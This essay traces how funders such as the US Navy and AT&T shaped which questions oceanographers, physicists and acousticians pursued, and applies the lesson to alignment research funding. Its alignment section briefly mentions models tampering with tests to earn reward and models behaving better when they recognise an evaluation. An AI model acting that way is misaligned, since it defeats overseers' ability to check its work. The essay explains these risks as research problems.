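# How funders' motives have steered research, and what that implies for alignment funding

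## What it means for a funder to steer research

Most funders of research want something in return, such as a weapon, a product or a good reputation. Historians and philosophers of science have long argued over how much these motives influence what scientists study and report. The same question now applies to AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to detect when they do not. AI companies, philanthropies and governments fund this research, each for its own reasons.

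In 1965 Frederick Aldrich, a biologist at Memorial University in Newfoundland, proposed to look for giant squid from *Alvin*, a small crewed submarine funded by the US Navy and run by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts. People knew the animal only from fishing nets and from bodies on beaches. Aldrich had reason to hurry, because he believed that giant squid came into Newfoundland's coastal waters about once in thirty years and that the 1960s were one of those times (Memorial University, *In search of a legend*). But sea life was not a Navy priority, and the Navy turned him down, according to Jouvenet's *L'océan sous surveillance* (2022). Japanese scientists took the first underwater pictures of a live giant squid in 2004 (Science News, *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*).

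One refusal is weak evidence, and the reason for this one may simply have been that *Alvin* was barely in service when Aldrich asked. Sharp and Shumaker (1977), in *DSRV ALVIN*, a review of the submarine's work written at Woods Hole, dated its readiness to the end of 1965. They also recorded that the original request to industry, funded by the Navy, was for a vessel fit for deep-sea biology as well as acoustics and sea-floor geology. The Navy then used *Alvin* for most of 1966, including 35 dives to find and raise a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain. In 1967 and 1968 biologists used it to tow for plankton, observe lobsters, try to watch right whales, and study the deep scattering layer, a band of mid-water animals that reflects sonar. The whale dives contributed to a study of natural sounds in the sea. So the Navy's submarine did carry biologists, and a good part of their work, though not the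 lobster observations, concerned sound.

### Agenda steering and conclusion bias

Agenda steering is a funder's influence on which questions researchers study. It can happen even when every answer is correct, so Aldrich's project could fail without anyone writing a false sentence. Conclusion bias is a funder's influence on what studies report or how their results are summarised. People often call both "tainted" research, and then offer a defence against one as a defence against both.

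Suppose a field has a hundred questions within reach and money for twenty, and the funder picks the twenty that bear on its own work. Even if careful research and peer review make all twenty answers correct, someone reading the papers won't learn what the other eighty questions were. The harm, if there is any, comes when the reader treats a lack of findings on a question as evidence about its answer. Naval oceanographers worked with underwater sound for decades, but few people asked how it affected animals. Naomi Oreskes, the historian whose book on the subject Science News reviewed, calls this "a domain of ignorance." It didn't require slanted papers, and a lack of research protects a funder whose equipment may do damage about as well as fudged results would.

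The usual checks on research can catch conclusion bias. Researchers can repeat an experiment, or compare company-funded trials of a drug with independent trials of the same drug. These checks don't detect agenda steering, because there is no second answer to compare. Finding it requires looking outside the papers, at budgets, rejected proposals, or what happened when the funder changed.

Some cases are hard to classify. When a drug company leaves trials with unwelcome results unpublished, every published paper may still be accurate. This is still conclusion bias, because researchers asked the question and got an answer, and withholding that answer distorts any summary of the evidence.

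A funder can steer research without acting in bad faith. Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* contrasts Oreskes's earlier work on deliberate corporate disinformation about tobacco and climate with the case of Navy-funded oceanography, where it finds "no malicious intent," only a set of circumstances that made some projects worth proposing. Every funder steers a little, because none can fund everything, so choosing isn't a fault in itself. The direction matters, and so does whether anyone else will pay for what the funder leaves out. The same patron can also open up one part of a field while underfunding another, which is what Oreskes (2020) meant when she called the money both "enabling and constricting" in *Science on a Mission*, a history of American oceanography under the Navy.

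Funders steer by several routes, and few of them involve telling a scientist what to do:

- The funder chooses questions, paying for proposals that serve its purposes and declining the rest.
- It chooses people, whose tastes (and later their students' tastes) go on choosing questions after the grant has run out.
- It controls the instruments or the data, as the Navy did with *Alvin*, and so decides who may use them and for what.
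- It keeps results secret, and outsiders can then neither build on them nor notice that somebody has already asked.
- It sets the test of success: a funder that rewards working devices will get devices.
- It withdraws, and a line of work that depended on one patron stops, whatever its scientists think of its value.

*Science on a Mission*, a review by the philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge that shares its title with Oreskes's book, draws a similar list from her cases and adds some subtler effects. A funder's practical problem can change how scientists picture the thing they study. It can also change how they later describe their own motives, which makes their accounts harder to use as evidence. Oceanographers used to joke about painting their projects blue, meaning that they presented work done out of curiosity as relevant to the Navy to get the money. Oreskes thinks they more often painted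 them white, presenting naval work as curiosity. Scientists who painted their projects blue were using the Navy, but if Oreskes is right, oceanographers' memories of free inquiry are poor evidence that they had it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, her answer to the question of who was using whom is that "it depends" on the period and the scientist.

### Forman, Kevles and the missing baseline

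The central argument among historians was about physics. In 1987 Paul Forman published a long, heavily quantitative article on American physics and national security, and Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, went through the figures in a lecture. Funding for basic physics, meaning open-ended research with no particular device in view, grew by a factor of 25 in about fifteen years, starting on the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of it in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, even though the United States had set up a civilian National Science Foundation in between. These shares include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but responsible for the nuclear weapons complex, and they would be lower if the commission were classed as civilian.

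According to Jouvenet, Forman concluded that military money had changed the character of the physical sciences, so that technical feats and gadgets took the place of understanding the laws of nature. Forman called such effects "distorting," a word historians have argued over sharply ever since. Stuart Leslie later made a related case about MIT and Stanford. According to Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), he argued that military priorities pushed research in directions a more traditional university would not have chosen.

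Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990). He accepted that defence agencies had been the main patrons of physics, but wrote that the field flourished and grew more varied under them. Particle physics did well, as did branches with obvious military uses, such as microelectronics, and physicists kept control of their own intellectual programme. His deeper objection was that "distorted" implies the military turned physicists away from some undistorted physics. He held that no such physics existed, because physics is whatever physicists do in a given period, and that historians should study what they did.

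The two positions need different evidence. To justify the word "distorted," Forman has to show that the content of physics changed, and that military patronage caused the change rather than the new techniques and puzzles that would have come out of the war anyway. The funding shares show that physicists depended on the military, but not how that dependence affected their work. Kevles needs evidence that physicists chose their problems for their own reasons. His best evidence is the accelerators, most of which the Atomic Energy Commission paid for. Physicists used them to discover many new particles, most of which had no obvious military use.

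Some later research partly supports Kevles. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examined quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that defenders of the distortion thesis liked to cite, and found the same people working on military devices and foundational questions at once. Its main example is a single physicist, Marlan Scully. His case refutes the idea that device work drove out fundamental work in every career, but it leaves open how the balance shifted across thousands of careers. According to Physics Today's *cold war science*, the historian Benjamin Wilson traced the field of nonlinear optics (roughly, how very intense light behaves in matter) to the hope in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. Both sides can cite this history, since a military purpose set the direction and the work produced a new field of physics.

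The claim that physicists "kept control" is also weak because scientists can choose their problems freely even when a patron has helped shape which problems interest them. Jouvenet quotes Oreskes's argument that patronage influenced what oceanographers worked on and, more importantly in her view, what they came to want to work on. If steering works this way, the evidence of free choice that Kevles relies on can't rule it out. But the steering thesis also becomes harder to test, because scientists who were steered would look much the same in the archive as those who weren't.

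Judging whether a funder steered research means asking what people would have studied had the funder been absent or different. Those two comparisons can give opposite answers. By Forman's figures, the budget for basic physics in 1954 was twenty-five times the prewar one, but only two per cent of it came from non-defence sources. That two per cent was very roughly half the prewar budget, and less after inflation. Without military money or a replacement for it, American physics might have been undistorted but tiny. A fairer comparison would be with a civilian agency spending the same sums, but nobody ran that experiment.

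*Alvin* has the same problem. Aldrich was refused a seat in the submarine, but without the Navy it would not have existed. A different owner might have let him dive, and he might have found nothing. In the mid-1970s the Navy, the National Science Foundation and the US ocean agency NOAA agreed to share the basic costs, with a committee to review the scientific projects. Science News credits the arrival of other funders with opening the way to the discovery of hot vents on the sea floor and the life around them. But Sharp and Shumaker record that by then a new spherical titanium hull, which came out of a Navy project, had doubled the working depth to 12,000 feet. It is unclear how much of the later science came from the new funders and how much from the new hull.

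Kevles seems right that there was no pure physics for military funding to distort, but the patron may still have made a difference. We can ask whether one patron's choices differ from another's without assuming an ideal of pure physics. Refused proposals, changes of funder, and fields with several patrons at once all help answer that question, though each only partially. Refused proposals, for instance, show what a funder turned down but not what scientists never bothered to propose.

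### Alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment research starts from the fact that developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They run a model on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks, and a program adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs score well. The resulting model can be very capable without anyone knowing exactly what goals it has learned.

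Specifying the goal is already hard, because training needs a score, and a score is a stand-in for what people want. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests.

Oversight gets harder as AI systems improve. A teacher can mark a model's school essay but can't easily check a vast program or a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, and so can't reliably reward good work over work that only looks good. One approach is to have a second model criticise the first one's answer for a human judge. Some researchers prefer not to count on solving this problem and work on AI control, which means keeping a system safe even if it is not aligned, for example by monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access.

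Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Researchers can read all of a model's internal numbers, which brain scientists can't do with a brain, but the numbers come without labels. Researchers try to work out what different patterns in them represent, partly to catch a model that gives the right answer for a bad reason. Evaluations test a model from the outside. They measure what it can do, such as help someone break into a computer network, or what it tends to do, such as whether it lies under pressure. Their main weakness is that a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test.

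Alignment theorists ask what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, or to accept correction that conflicts with its goal, and whether anyone can prove things about systems more capable than those that exist. Their work needs little computing power and produces little that anyone could put into a product.

These problems appeal to different funders. Governments, including their defence agencies, have to consider security and often a domestic industry. Philanthropies spend donors' money according to which risks the donors and staff believe matter. AI companies need models that customers will trust, so they have a commercial reason to care about some of this research and much less reason to care about the rest. They also own the models, so outside researchers can study their most advanced systems only as far as the companies allow. Aldrich was in roughly the same position with the Navy's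 submarine.

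## How telephone and naval money chose the questions in acoustics

Acoustics had two very large American funders in the twentieth century. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) paid physicists to study hearing and speech from the 1910s, first at its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, and from 1925 at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The US Navy funded research on underwater sound from the Second World War onward. Both funded work that has lasted, but they left out questions they had no use for.

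### What AT&T needed to know about the ear

AT&T's long telephone lines delivered weak and distorted speech. Its engineers put the first vacuum-tube amplifiers into the network in January 1915, and the company was looking for physicists who understood electrons. Every January it renewed a job offer to Harvey Fletcher, who had worked with Robert Millikan on measuring the electron's charge, and in 1916 he accepted. Allen (1996), in *Harvey Fletcher's role in the creation of communication acoustics*, thinks Fletcher also had a personal motive, because his father had gone deaf over three days at 55. Allen worked for AT&T and plainly admires Fletcher, but he describes the technical work in enough detail for readers to check it.

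In a 1923 paper on loudness, Fletcher explained the company's interest. In the telephone business, he wrote, "the commodity being delivered to the customers is reproduced speech." A company that sells reproduced speech needs a way to measure its quality, and in 1920 nobody had one.

In the articulation tests Fletcher's group used, a talker read nonsense syllables such as "wif" over a telephone circuit and listeners wrote down what they heard. The syllables meant nothing, so listeners couldn't fill gaps by guessing. A listener had to get all three sounds right to get a three-sound syllable right, and Fletcher found that the success rate for syllables was close to the cube of the rate for single sounds. Listeners who caught 90 per cent of the sounds would catch about 73 per cent of the syllables.

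Fletcher then filtered the speech to find out which frequencies mattered. Half the energy of speech lay below about 400 cycles per second, but the midpoint for understanding was much higher, at 1,550 cycles. Listeners scored 65 per cent whether they heard only the frequencies below that point or only those above it. Because the two scores added up to more than 100 per cent, he looked for a measure that combined more simply, and found that the error rates multiply. If listeners miss 10 per cent of sounds with the low band alone and 20 per cent with the high band alone, they miss 2 per cent with both, as if the ear had an independent try at each sound in each band.

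Multiplying errors is the same as adding their logarithms, and this gave Fletcher his articulation index:

A = log(1 − s) / log(1 − 0.985)

Here s is the share of sounds heard correctly, and 0.985 is the best average score under ideal conditions. The index runs from 0, when nothing gets through, to 1. In the example above, the low band contributes 0.55 and the high band 0.38, for a total of 0.93. An engineer who knew a circuit's frequency response and noise could now calculate how well people would understand each other on it. This saved a great deal of slow testing with listeners, as Strong and Allen point out in *Harvey Fletcher*. Bell engineers had previously counted only volume when rating circuits, but from about 1926 they also marked them down for distortion and noise.

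The results were worth money because of carrier telephony, which puts many calls on one line by shifting each to its own band of frequencies. A carrier band 48 kilohertz wide (a kilohertz is a thousand cycles per second) holds twelve calls at 4 kilohertz each, but only six at 8. Young people can hear up to about 20 kilohertz, and sending that full range would leave room for only two calls. *Audible Frequency Ranges of Music, Speech and Noise*, a Bell Labs paper on listening tests, states openly that knowledge of what people can hear, and of what they will accept, gains importance as design "becomes more a matter of economics".

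In 1930 the Bell System's design standard for a call ran from about 250 to 2,750 cycles (*Transmitted Frequency Range for Telephone Message Circuits*, 1930). Seven years later the company was developing twelve-channel systems with calls spaced 4,000 cycles apart. Affel (1937) explained the choice in *Transmitted Frequency Range for Circuits in Broad-Band Systems*. Keeping the old range would have needed a spacing of only about 3,000 cycles, so sixteen calls would have fit in the 48,000 cycles used by the twelve channels.

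Affel's costings show that the saving was smaller than one would expect from the number of calls. Loss in a coaxial cable rises roughly with the square root of frequency, so a band one-third wider needs only about 15 per cent more repeaters, the amplifiers along the line. The cable and the equipment at its ends cost the same, and on long routes the wider band added about five per cent to the cost of a circuit. By the same rough arithmetic, going from 4 to 8 kilohertz would add about 14 per cent. But where an existing cable fixed the top frequency, doubling the width of each call's band halved the number of calls the cable could carry.

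AT&T therefore used its knowledge of hearing partly to give customers more than the minimum. Tests suggested that raising the upper frequency limit from 2,750 to 3,600 cycles per second helped listeners as much as cutting the circuit's loss by 3 to 4 decibels, and Affel expected callers to ask each other to repeat things less often. This doesn't fit well with the view that AT&T, as a monopoly, cut speech quality as far as it could.

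### What the telephone company left aside

Sterne (2012), in *MP3*, traced the digital music format back to the telephone industry's hearing research of the 1910s. He calls the industry's use of this research "perceptual technics," which he defines as "the application of perceptual research for the purposes of economizing signals." If the ear won't miss part of a signal, the company can leave it out and sell the space. According to Whiki's *Sterne 2012*, a set of page-by-page notes on the book, Sterne also argues that this research "separated the process of hearing from the meaning of what was heard." Mills (2011), in *On Disability and Cybernetics*, similarly finds that telephone engineers treated speech as a material good and took no interest in what it meant.

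The articulation test supports them, since people can score well on it in a language they don't know. But others were studying meaning, including the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whom Mills herself describes. In the same years, he was building a theory of signs that left the physical sound to others. So the neglect of meaning at Bell Labs looks more like a division of labour than a general gap in knowledge.

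The treatment of deaf people is a more serious case. In 1925 the psychologist Robert Gault asked Fletcher for telephone receivers that would let deaf people feel speech with their thumbs, and Bell Labs later supplied a version that split the voice into five bands, one for each finger. In the 1920s the AT&T engineer Homer Dudley, hoping to fit more calls on a transatlantic cable, designed the vocoder, which broke speech into bands and sent only a description of each. After the war, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combined these ideas in a "hearing glove," which transmitted speech poorly. Mills notes that hands can probably communicate faster by signing or spelling, and concludes that the engineers cared more about fitting deaf people into spoken conversation than about efficiency. In an earlier article, *Deaf Jam* (2010), she called deafness an "assistive pretext"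 for engineers who soon moved on to more profitable uses of their devices.

"Pretext" seems too strong a word for Fletcher, whose group developed hearing aids, instruments for testing hearing and an artificial larynx, all of which Western Electric later manufactured. The telephone company also can't be solely responsible for the preference for speech over signing, since Mills traces the interest in speech through touch to the deaf education of the eighteenth century. AT&T's money gave one side of an existing argument expensive instruments and able physicists, while the people who wanted research on signing had no comparable patron.

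Fletcher's own career allows a small comparison of his research before and after he left Bell Labs. He published on musical tones in 1924, and in 1933 he and the conductor Leopold Stokowski sent the sound of the Philadelphia Orchestra to Washington in three channels. But Strong and Allen record that he took up active research in musical acoustics only after retiring several times, first from Bell Labs in 1949 and later from university posts. He and his colleagues then recorded pianos, organs and strings, rebuilt their tones electronically, and asked listeners to tell which was which. He may simply have had more time, but he had been interested in the subject for decades, and telephone work had come first.

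AT&T also kept its best method to itself. Fletcher wrote up the articulation index in an internal memorandum in April 1921, and Allen names only six people with access to the records. Outsiders could read related experiments in Fletcher's papers and his 1929 book, but not the full method, so anyone who wondered how the parts of the speech signal combine to make it intelligible had to start more or less from scratch. In 1943 Fletcher gave an internal report on the method to Leo Beranek, a Harvard acoustician who was trying to make speech intelligible in military aircraft. Beranek pressed for publication after the war, and *Factors Governing the Intelligibility of Speech Sounds* (French and Steinberg, 1947) described the method twenty-six years after Fletcher's memorandum.

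The Acoustical Society of America also began at Bell Labs, where about forty people met on 27 December 1928 and decided to form it. The following May they elected Fletcher its first president. Allen lists two dozen scientists who worked on speech and hearing at Bell Labs in this period, so the company's view of which problems were important must have carried weight in such a small field. Telephone engineers' ways of thinking reached public life as well. *The Audiogram of Robert Wegel & Edmund Fowler*, from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, describes how researchers first measured city noise with equipment from hearing tests and telephone engineering. It finds that today's ideas about noise carry traces of "transmission impairment," the telephone engineer's term for whatever gets in the way of a message.

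The funders' influence on the questions doesn't make the findings wrong. Before Fletcher, published estimates of the quietest sound a person can hear varied widely because nobody had a calibrated source of sound. His group fixed that, and Bell engineers tested the articulation model on hundreds of combinations of circuit conditions. AT&T had good reason to want accurate answers, because an error would have gone into the design of its network.

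### How the ocean carries sound

AT&T could design its telephone lines to suit the human voice, but the Navy had to work with the sea as it was. The sea turned out to contain a natural channel that carries sound over long distances.

Sound travels faster in warm water than in cold, by 3 or 4 metres per second for each degree Celsius, and faster under pressure, by a little under 2 metres per second for each hundred metres of depth. (Salt has only a small effect in the open ocean.) At the surface of a warm ocean, with the water at 20°C, the speed is about 1,520 metres per second. Below the surface, the temperature drops steeply through the thermocline, the layer between warm surface water and the cold deep, and sound slows down. It is slowest roughly a kilometre down, where the water is near 4°C and the speed is about 1,480 metres per second. Deeper still, the temperature hardly changes while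 the pressure keeps rising, so sound speeds up again, to about 1,540 metres per second at 5,000 metres.

Sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly. The part of the wave in faster water gets ahead of the rest, so the wave turns, as a rowing boat does when one oar pulls harder. Sound that starts in the layer where it travels slowest and heads slightly upwards or downwards enters faster water and bends back towards the layer. At the speeds given above, any sound that sets out within about 13 degrees of the horizontal weaves along this layer, called the deep sound channel, without touching the surface or the bottom.

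Sound in the channel loses little energy to the waves above or the mud below. It also spreads sideways but hardly at all up and down, so spreading weakens it only a thousandfold between one kilometre and a thousand kilometres from its source, compared with a millionfold for sound that spreads in all directions. Seawater absorbs little low-frequency sound, and a submarine's machinery and propellers produce plenty of it. Submarines run well above the middle of the channel, but some of their noise still takes these deep paths.

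Weir (2017), in *The Navy, Science, and Professional History*, names J. Lamar Worzel, a student of the geophysicist Maurice Ewing, as a co-discoverer of the underwater sound channel. The first plan for using the channel was SOFAR, short for "sound fixing and ranging." A pilot down at sea would drop a small charge set to explode at the channel's depth, and distant shore stations would work out the position from when the sound reached each of them. If the sound reached one station a second later than another, that station was about a kilometre and a half farther from the explosion.

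In May 1950 Frederick Hunt, of Harvard's underwater sound laboratory, issued a secret report on the possibility of shore-based listening stations that could search an entire ocean for submarines in an hour. That summer the Navy brought scientists and officers together in a study called Project Hartwell, and Weir dates the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) from that study. The system was made up of rows of microphones on the sea floor, wired to stations on land. It sent out no sound, so submarine crews could not tell that anyone was listening.

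The Navy's reliance on sonar explains much of what it wanted to know about the ocean. It needed the temperature at every depth because temperature determines how sound bends. The thermocline, for example, can bend a ship's sonar beam downwards and leave a shadow where a submarine can hide. Currents mattered because they move warm and cold water, which changes the paths sound takes. Maps of the sea floor showed where ridges would block sound and where to lay microphones, and submarines needed them for navigation. The Navy was interested in animals mainly when they made noise or reflected sonar, which is how some of its money reached research on whales.

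### Oreskes's cases

Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* examines how laboratories took up this list. In her first case, the Navy's practical needs led researchers to a good scientific problem. Henry Stommel, a physical oceanographer at Woods Hole, and Arnold Arons built a model of how the deep ocean circulates. Cold water sinks near the poles, spreads through the depths and slowly rises elsewhere. This rising water meets heat mixing down from above, which keeps the thermocline in place. The Navy cared about the thermocline because of sonar. Watkins and Ohnesorge quote Oreskes's conclusion that this concern drew attention to "an aspect of the ocean that just about everyone else had ignored."

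Stommel and his colleague William von Arx were nonetheless leaders of what people called the Woods Hole Palace Revolt. A group of scientists there objected that the Navy had too much influence on the institution's priorities and that Woods Hole was drifting away from basic science. Watkins and Ohnesorge describe this as at least a perception that naval money pulled research towards applied work. I would not conclude more than that, because a fear of being steered is weaker evidence than a changed research programme, and the Navy had supported some of Stommel's best work.

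Secrecy did more measurable harm. The Navy surveyed the sea floor in great detail and found undersea mountains, trenches and long mid-ocean ridges. In Oreskes's words, quoted by Science News, the Navy "did not care why there were ridges and escarpments," only where they were. Geologists wanted to know why, and Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at the ridges and spreads outwards. His idea became part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer layer consists of moving plates. But the best evidence was classified, and only US citizens could get clearance to see it. Scientists with access couldn't debate it openly, and Oreskes holds that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics. Some published deliberately blurred maps of the ocean floor, which showed its overall shape but not the underlying measurements.

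The Navy thus paid for the evidence and delayed its use. Weir, who generally defends the Navy, accepts the complaint about secrecy. He repeats the historian Michael Dennis's question of whether people would have accepted global warming sooner if the Navy had released its climate data earlier, and adds that declassification is still too slow.

Oreskes argues that the Navy wanted the submarine *Alvin* for salvage and for work on underwater sound, and that oceanographers at first showed little interest. Issues in Science and Technology quotes her description of *Alvin* as "a solution in search of a problem." She set out to correct the more flattering story that scientists wanted *Alvin* to look for hot vents on the mid-ocean ridges. The vents, and the animals around them that live on chemical energy instead of sunlight, were discovered later. Her account of the order of events is persuasive,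 though the original request to industry did mention biology. Weir, writing about an article she published in 2003, complains that she never connected *Alvin* with the 1963 loss of the nuclear submarine *Thresher*, which made the Navy look harder at deep-diving vessels. If he is right, the Navy's motive was still military, though not the one she identified.

Research on ocean acoustics most clearly neglected living things. In the 1990s oceanographers proposed to measure the warming of the sea by sending loud pulses through the deep sound channel. A pulse takes nearly an hour to travel 5,000 kilometres, and if the water along the way warms by a hundredth of a degree, it arrives about a tenth of a second early. The physics was correct, but marine biologists and members of the public asked what the noise would do to marine mammals, and the oceanographers had no good answer. Issues in Science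 and Technology attributes this to the decades oceanographers had spent on purely physical questions, during which they built few ties with biologists.

### Briscoe's reply and Fye's letter

Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer, reviewed the book in 2021 and rejected its thesis. He had worked at Woods Hole in the early 1970s and was later a programme manager and division director at the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for most of this science. His career gave him a stake in the question, but also knowledge that the archives don't contain.

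According to Briscoe, ONR managers had explicit instructions to find the best people, fund them without fuss and let them do what they wanted. He had worked down the hall from Stommel and von Arx, and to his knowledge nobody in the Navy ever told either of them what to do. He wrote that the scientists of the period, apart from a few dissenters, did not seem to feel constrained.

Briscoe reports that in the early 1970s he and his colleagues sent proposals to ONR and got the money. Later they came across an ONR document describing the "military relevance" of their work. It included claims that appeared in none of their proposals or conversations and were "entirely made up at ONR." The staff had written them so that the scientists could go on with the research they had proposed. This was just after the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to have a military purpose, and Briscoe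 concludes that the law changed little at ONR.

Briscoe also thinks Oreskes relies on a false choice between pure research and research that serves a patron. He recommends *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) by Donald Stokes, who argued that work can aim at both basic understanding and practical use. Briscoe sees no reason to call research directed when a scientist picks a question out of curiosity and the Navy finds the answer useful. He points out that the Defense Department's own budget definition of basic research referred to "long-term national security needs", not immediate ones.

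On the giant squid, Briscoe replies that no funder can pay for everything, and that the Navy narrowed the range by favouring broad areas such as physical oceanography and geophysics. He accuses Oreskes of blaming directed funding for problems that came from secrecy, and of treating ONR as if it were the same as the parts of the Navy that built ships. He notes that ONR did pay for National Research Council studies of sound and marine mammals without directing them, which he knows because he funded them himself. Her chapter on burying radioactive waste in the seabed concerns a case that did not involve military money. It comes closest to conclusion bias, since it describes a Woods Hole administrator who disputed or disregarded evidence against a plan that might have brought in government funding. Briscoe suggests that the administrator may just have disliked admitting a mistake.

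Weir supports much of this from the administrative side. Two of ONR's early managers, Gordon Lill and Arthur Maxwell, told him that they wrote the rules as they went along. They gave money to institution directors they trusted, many of them friends from the war, and let the directors decide how to spend it. Columbus Iselin, who directed Woods Hole, said that without ONR he and his colleagues could have done little more than explore the nearby bay in their smallest boat. Weir also cites the historian Kai-Heinrich Barth on seismology, where government funding grew thirtyfold because of the need to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Barth found that seismologists got the science they wanted while also providing the monitoring the government wanted.

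Oreskes closes her book with contrary evidence, a 1959 letter about the cost of running ships from Paul Fye, the director of Woods Hole, to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Fye called ONR's support generous and said it had not restricted specific research in physical oceanography. But he said the money was too little to let the institution plan its voyages freely. Research programmes had always depended to some extent on sharing ships with military projects, and this, he wrote, "has invariably influenced to some degree the direction of the research itself."

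Briscoe objects that Fye was asking the NSF for money and wrote what would sound good there. That is a fair reason for caution, but Fye also praises ONR in the letter, which an applicant trying to exaggerate could have left out. He describes a specific mechanism, in which a scientist may be free to choose any question but still have to answer it wherever the ship is going. Briscoe's memories and Fye's letter can therefore both be accurate, since nobody told Stommel what to think about but the sailing schedule still favoured some work over other work.

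### What the evidence supports

Briscoe successfully rebuts the charge that naval money corrupted research results. He says Oreskes found no case of this, and her cases from naval oceanography are indeed about priorities, secrecy and access. His reply is much weaker against the claim that the money steered the research agenda. By his own account, ONR would fund nearly anything in the ocean with even a remote connection to national security, and it preferred physical oceanography and geophysics. An official could easily invent a military use for a study of deep currents, but would have found it harder to invent one for a study of the habits of giant squid.

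The two sides are closer on the choice between fields than their tone suggests. Weir writes that the Navy paid little attention to marine biology and that the subject was short of money after the war. The evidence for steering within physical oceanography is weaker and rests mainly on the revolt, Fye's letter and the history of the thermocline. *Even underwater, money talks* (Prescod-Weinstein, 2022) draws another lesson from the book, that scientists with enough standing could affect how military money turned into results. Stommel had that standing, so his freedom is little evidence of how much freedom a junior biologist had.

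Watkins and Ohnesorge stress that these were the effects of a funding monopoly, which weakens Briscoe's point that nobody can fund everything. When there are many funders, a scientist refused by one can apply to another. For several years after the war, ONR was almost the only federal source of money for ocean research. Briscoe adds that in the 1950s the NSF decided not to fund anything ONR was already funding. That policy should have directed civilian money towards the subjects the Navy ignored, but the NSF had little money.

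Recollections of freedom, including Briscoe's, can't settle the question if oceanographers did paint their projects white. Some may have done so sincerely. Watkins and Ohnesorge mention scientists who shared the Navy's anti-communism and so took certain of its priorities for granted. This is a problem for philosophers who hold that values may legitimately guide research as long as scientists are open about them. But Briscoe's story about the invented relevance statements also gives reason to doubt the archives. A historian who found those statements in a file, without knowing how ONR staff had produced them, would take them as proof that the Navy had directed the work.

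A count of what ONR funded and refused in each field would depend less on writers' motives than memories and official justifications do, since those were meant for an audience. Weir says most of the ONR papers on oceanography are no longer secret, and he faults Oreskes's 2003 article for not using them.

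## How patrons kept and dropped lines of dolphin and whale research

Several patrons paid for research on whales and dolphins in the twentieth century, for different reasons. At first the main interest was whaling. Britain sent research ships to the Antarctic for the long-running Discovery Investigations, partly to find a basis for regulating the hunt and partly to advance its territorial ambitions there. *The Sounding of the Whale* (Burnett, 2012) describes biologists doing their fieldwork at whaling stations, where carcasses were cut up and boiled. Biologists could learn from a dead whale what it had eaten and whether it was pregnant, but not how it had used its voice.

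The US Navy was interested in live animals, mainly in the sounds they made. According to *Military Cetology* (Ritts and Shiga, 2016), a history that draws on twenty-five interviews with whale scientists, research turned from carcasses to live animals during the Second World War. After the war, the Office of Naval Research became an important supporter of whale science, while the budgets of civilian agencies grew much less.

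### The Navy's dolphins

The Navy first hoped that dolphins would help it build faster torpedoes. Dolphins seemed to swim more easily than their muscles should allow, which suggested that their skin or shape reduced drag. Colby records in *Tuffy's Cold War* that Max Kramer, a German engineer who came to the United States after the war, used Navy money to study dolphin anatomy and invented a coating modelled on the skin. In 1960 a naval weapons station in California acquired a dolphin called Knotty to study how she swam. The engineers Lang and Daybell reported in 1963 finding nothing unusual about her drag or muscle power.

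Echolocation was more promising. In 1959 researchers at a Californian oceanarium proved that bottlenose dolphins find objects by sending out clicks and listening to the echoes. Naval sonar works on the same principle, but the dolphins were better at it. The psychologist Winthrop Kellogg found that they could tell larger food fish from smaller ones by the echo alone, and a similar ability would have helped sonar operators tell submarines from whales.

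The Navy also wanted dolphins to work as divers. It opened a research facility at Point Mugu, California, in the autumn of 1962, and its best-known animal was Tuffy, a bottlenose dolphin who bit people. Deborah Duffield, a biology student, won him over in the summer of 1964, partly by giving him free time when he chose what they did. The next year he made seven successful trips carrying mail to Sealab II, an underwater station 205 feet down, though he stopped obeying commands when the divers no longer gave him fish. He then led Navy divers to a missile cradle worth $4,700 on the sea floor.

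Here the Navy could easily judge success by whether the dolphin found the cradle. The programme has lasted, and in 2010 the Navy kept about 75 dolphins in San Diego, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Off the Dolphin Deep End* (2010), a summary of an article by Burnett.

### John Lilly and his funders

John Lilly, a physician who studied the brain, wanted to talk with dolphins. His first large patron was the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), a government laboratory near Washington. *On ‘modified human agents’* (Williams, 2019) reports that NIMH's director offered him a research budget of about $50,000 a year in 1952, and that Lilly asked for nearly twice that for ten years. He had already put 25 electrodes into a monkey's cortex and connected each to a small light, so that a film camera could record the brain's activity as a changing pattern, and he hoped eventually to use a thousand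 electrodes.

Lilly also sent current into monkeys' brains. At points he called start zones, a monkey would press a switch to get more current, and at stop zones it would press the switch to end it. Military and intelligence officials took an interest, since this was the height of the American scare about communist brainwashing. In an unpublished paper of the late 1950s, Lilly wrote that his techniques might give "push-button control" over a person's motives and consciousness. He later presented himself as having resisted military money, but Williams reads the paper as plain evidence that he was ready to fit his research to military aims.

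In 1955 Lilly and seven other researchers went to Marine Studios, an oceanarium in Florida, to map a dolphin's cortex. Their anaesthetics and respirator failed, and they put down five dolphins. Lilly returned in 1957 and 1958 with electrodes he could insert into the brain of a conscious animal, and killed three more. He came away believing that dolphins learned to work a switch much faster than monkeys. Burnett points out that the switch was within reach of the dolphin's beak, so the animal might have pressed it in a convulsion or while trying to get free. Lilly also thought that an injured dolphin had called to others for help, and when he played back his tapes he heard dolphins copying human voices.

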